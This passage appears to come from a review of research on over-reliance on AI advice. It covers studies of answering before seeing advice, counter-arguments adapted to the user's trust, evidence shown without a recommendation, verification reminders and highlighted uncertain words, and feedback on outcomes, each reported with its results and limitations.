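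The researchers also split people by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions (the right ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. Only the first rise was significant. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally, by 21 and 17 points, so whether forcing seems to help people who enjoy thinking more than others depends on the score used. Yet these people's trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their preference from 3.75 to 3.44, while the others' ratings did not change significantly.

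### Does answering first help?

Most experiments on appropriate reliance ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, so it matters whether answering first changes their behaviour. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 298 people on the student drop-out task. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, while the others made their own prediction first and could then revise it. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

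Answering first made over-reliance worse, both with and without explanations. The odds of ending up with the AI's wrong answer were about 1.6 times as high (p = .001), which would raise a rate of 50% to 61%. People who answered first also took longer to complete the whole study, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

Earlier experiments had found the opposite. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who have already spent time on a case become more open to a second opinion. But everyone judged the same 15 students, so the result depends on only four wrong predictions, and participants received no reward for being right. The result is good evidence that answering first is not a dependable safeguard, but weaker evidence that it usually does harm.

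The order of the steps also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among people who saw the advice immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. An experiment that uses only one order could therefore find that explanations raise trust when the other order would have shown that they lower it.

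### Reasons against the AI's answer

An explanation usually supports the AI's answer. Bansal et al. and Si et al. found signs that people accept fewer wrong answers when they also see the case for the alternative. But an argument against a right answer may lead people to reject it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to limit this by showing counter-arguments only to people who seemed too trusting.

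Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each problem, people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

These ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

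The adaptive version used the latest trust rating to decide what to show. If the rating was below 5, people saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw one or two reasons the answer might be wrong. In between, they saw no explanation.

Adapting to trust in this way cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Inappropriate reliance here is the share of right advice that people rejected plus the share of wrong advice they accepted, so any rise in one kind of mistake was smaller than the fall in the other. But these are the best results from several comparisons, and they cover only moments when trust was low or high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Across all disagreements, the gains from counter-arguments were smaller.

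The researchers repeated the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group:

| When people and the AI first disagreed | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, trust below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, trust above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, trust below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Showing the same explanations every time worked less well. Always showing doctors supporting explanations even lowered their accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see an explanation see more misleading ones and stop taking them seriously.

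Some of the benefit may come from having time to think. When trust was high, a 10-second wait before answering reduced over-reliance, even without an explanation. A 10-second "AI is thinking" message did not help when trust was low, so people who doubt an AI apparently need reasons more than a delay.

A weakness of the comparison is that explanations can change trust, so the low-trust moments in the adaptive group may have involved different people and problems from those in the group without explanations. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but it can't guarantee that they are still alike at moments the researchers picked out later.

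A working system would also need a measure of its user's trust, which these experiments got by asking people to rate it after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier answers, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. The estimates correlated only weakly to moderately with people's ratings (0.25 to 0.51), and none was good at identifying moments of low or high trust. The loan officer could rate her trust after each file, but she would soon tire of it, and she wouldn't know by then whether the model had been right. Srinivasan and Thomason also warn that a system that tracks trust could be used to manipulate people.

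### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that over-trust starts with the recommendation. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most AI advice resembles Bluster's. Once people have a recommendation, they tend to fixate on it, and the explanation does little to help them judge other options.

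In Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, the loan officer might say she is inclined to approve. The system would list the applicant's steady job as evidence for approval and the two missed payments as evidence against it. If she asked, it would also list the evidence for and against rejection. Other researchers call this hypothesis-driven support.

Miller bases the idea on how good decision-makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it did best.

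He recommends the approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more effort. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people, all but three preferred Prudence, but people's preferences have been a poor guide to which explanations help them.

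Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each fact about a house supported each price, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log(P(fact if the hypothesis is true) / P(fact if it is false))

In the loan example, suppose 30% of people who default had missed two payments, compared with 5% of people who repay. Missing two payments then has a weight of log(0.30 / 0.05), or about 1.8, in favour of default. If 20% of people who default and 40% of people who repay have held the same job for years, a long spell in one job has a weight of log(0.20 / 0.40), or about −0.7, which counts against default.

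One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for and against it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. The third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the answer.

| | Answer and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
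| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by about 20 points whichever evidence people saw. It also made people less likely to reach the right answer when the AI had it. That drop was only 6.6 points for people who could compare all three prices, and they took no longer and scored better on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence. The drop was far larger for people who saw the evidence for only one unnamed price, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence referred to.

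The AI was right on only half of the houses, which favors a design that discourages people from agreeing with it. By the formula, a gain of 20.6 points and a loss of 6.6 would cancel out if the AI were right about 76% of the time. The true break-even point is probably lower, because with three prices to choose from, a person can reject the AI's wrong price and still pick another wrong one.

Evidence can also mislead people as badly as a recommendation. For one expensive house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and strong evidence counted against a high price. When Le and colleagues asked a separate group to explain their choices, everyone who saw the evidence on every price wrongly chose medium.

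A second test, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), had 290 people decide whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who saw only a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9.

However, the groups made different kinds of mistakes. If half of the themes are real, a person who spots 60% of the real ones and wrongly accepts 20% of the false ones would be right 70% of the time. So would a person who spots 70% and wrongly accepts 30%, but the second person accepts themes on weaker evidence. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed before accepting a theme. People who received recommendations needed less than people without AI, and those who also received an explanation needed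 the least. People who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people without AI.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it is less clear whether it does harm. On their scale, zero means no leaning towards yes or no, and people without AI scored about 1.16, a strong reluctance to say yes. Recommendations moved people a little closer to neutral. Being readier to say yes would be bad for a detective who mustn't accuse the innocent, but possibly good for a doctor who mustn't miss a cancer.

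Users may not want to give up recommendations either. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants given vignettes of medical emergencies ranked an AI's summary of the information as more effective than no AI, whether or not it came with a recommendation. But in their overall rankings, they significantly preferred the summary to no AI only when it included a recommendation.

### Warnings, marked words and missing answers

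Changing a chatbot's text takes less work than redesigning the whole decision process. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such changes with 400 people, who answered two hard LSAT questions and estimated how many beans or sweets were in two jars. They first answered alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers ensured that the LSAT advice was right about half the time.

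One version added a standing reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted in red or pink the words the model had generated with the lowest confidence. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. The table covers the LSAT questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
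|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting most clearly shows the trade-off between rejecting wrong advice and following right advice. People rejected 18 percentage points more of the wrong advice but followed 14 points less of the right advice. The drop could be due to chance (p = .1), but it is nearly as large as the gain. People who saw highlights also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlights marked words that the model might easily have phrased differently, rather than claims that might be false, so readers may have learned little from them.

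Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice (p = .04), and it added hardly any time. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under both right and wrong advice, so it gave no clue about which was which. It may have prompted people to check. But the improvement did not appear on the jars, and each person saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing such a warning once they see it every day.

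Leaving out the answer had the largest drawbacks on the jars, where people had to finish the arithmetic themselves. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, people also took nearly twice as long over the advice as those who saw the ordinary version. This fits the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people skip a check when it takes more effort than it seems worth. An AI can also make people work by asking them questions, as in one version of the small meal-choice experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra.

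None of the three changes made final answers significantly more accurate on either task. People also could not tell when they had misjudged the advice. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they judged it correctly (p = .02).

### Telling people whether they were right

People might learn when to trust an AI if they found out how its advice had turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found only 10 in which participants were told the correct answers during the main task. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better or worse people with AI did than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

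| | Difference | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 | 272 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 | 98 |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

When people received feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform either alone, especially when the AI also explained its answers. Without feedback, explanations were associated with clearly worse performance than the better of the two achieved alone. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe.

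The positive result for explanations with feedback comes from only four papers, and its interval includes zero. Two of the four, both discussed earlier, disagree. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, with or without explanations, but this is easier to achieve when the person and the AI are about equally good at the task. In the income and reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, few people did better than the AI. Explanations with feedback also didn't help in the experiment on persuasive wording.

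Berger and colleagues adjusted, one at a time, for the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the pattern didn't change. But none of the 10 papers assigned feedback at random, so papers that gave feedback may differ from those that didn't in ways nobody recorded. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that randomly assign feedback.

Feedback is also hard to give when outcomes take years to appear, as with loans. A bank could instead train its officers on old applications with known outcomes, but those would cover only people it had lent money to.
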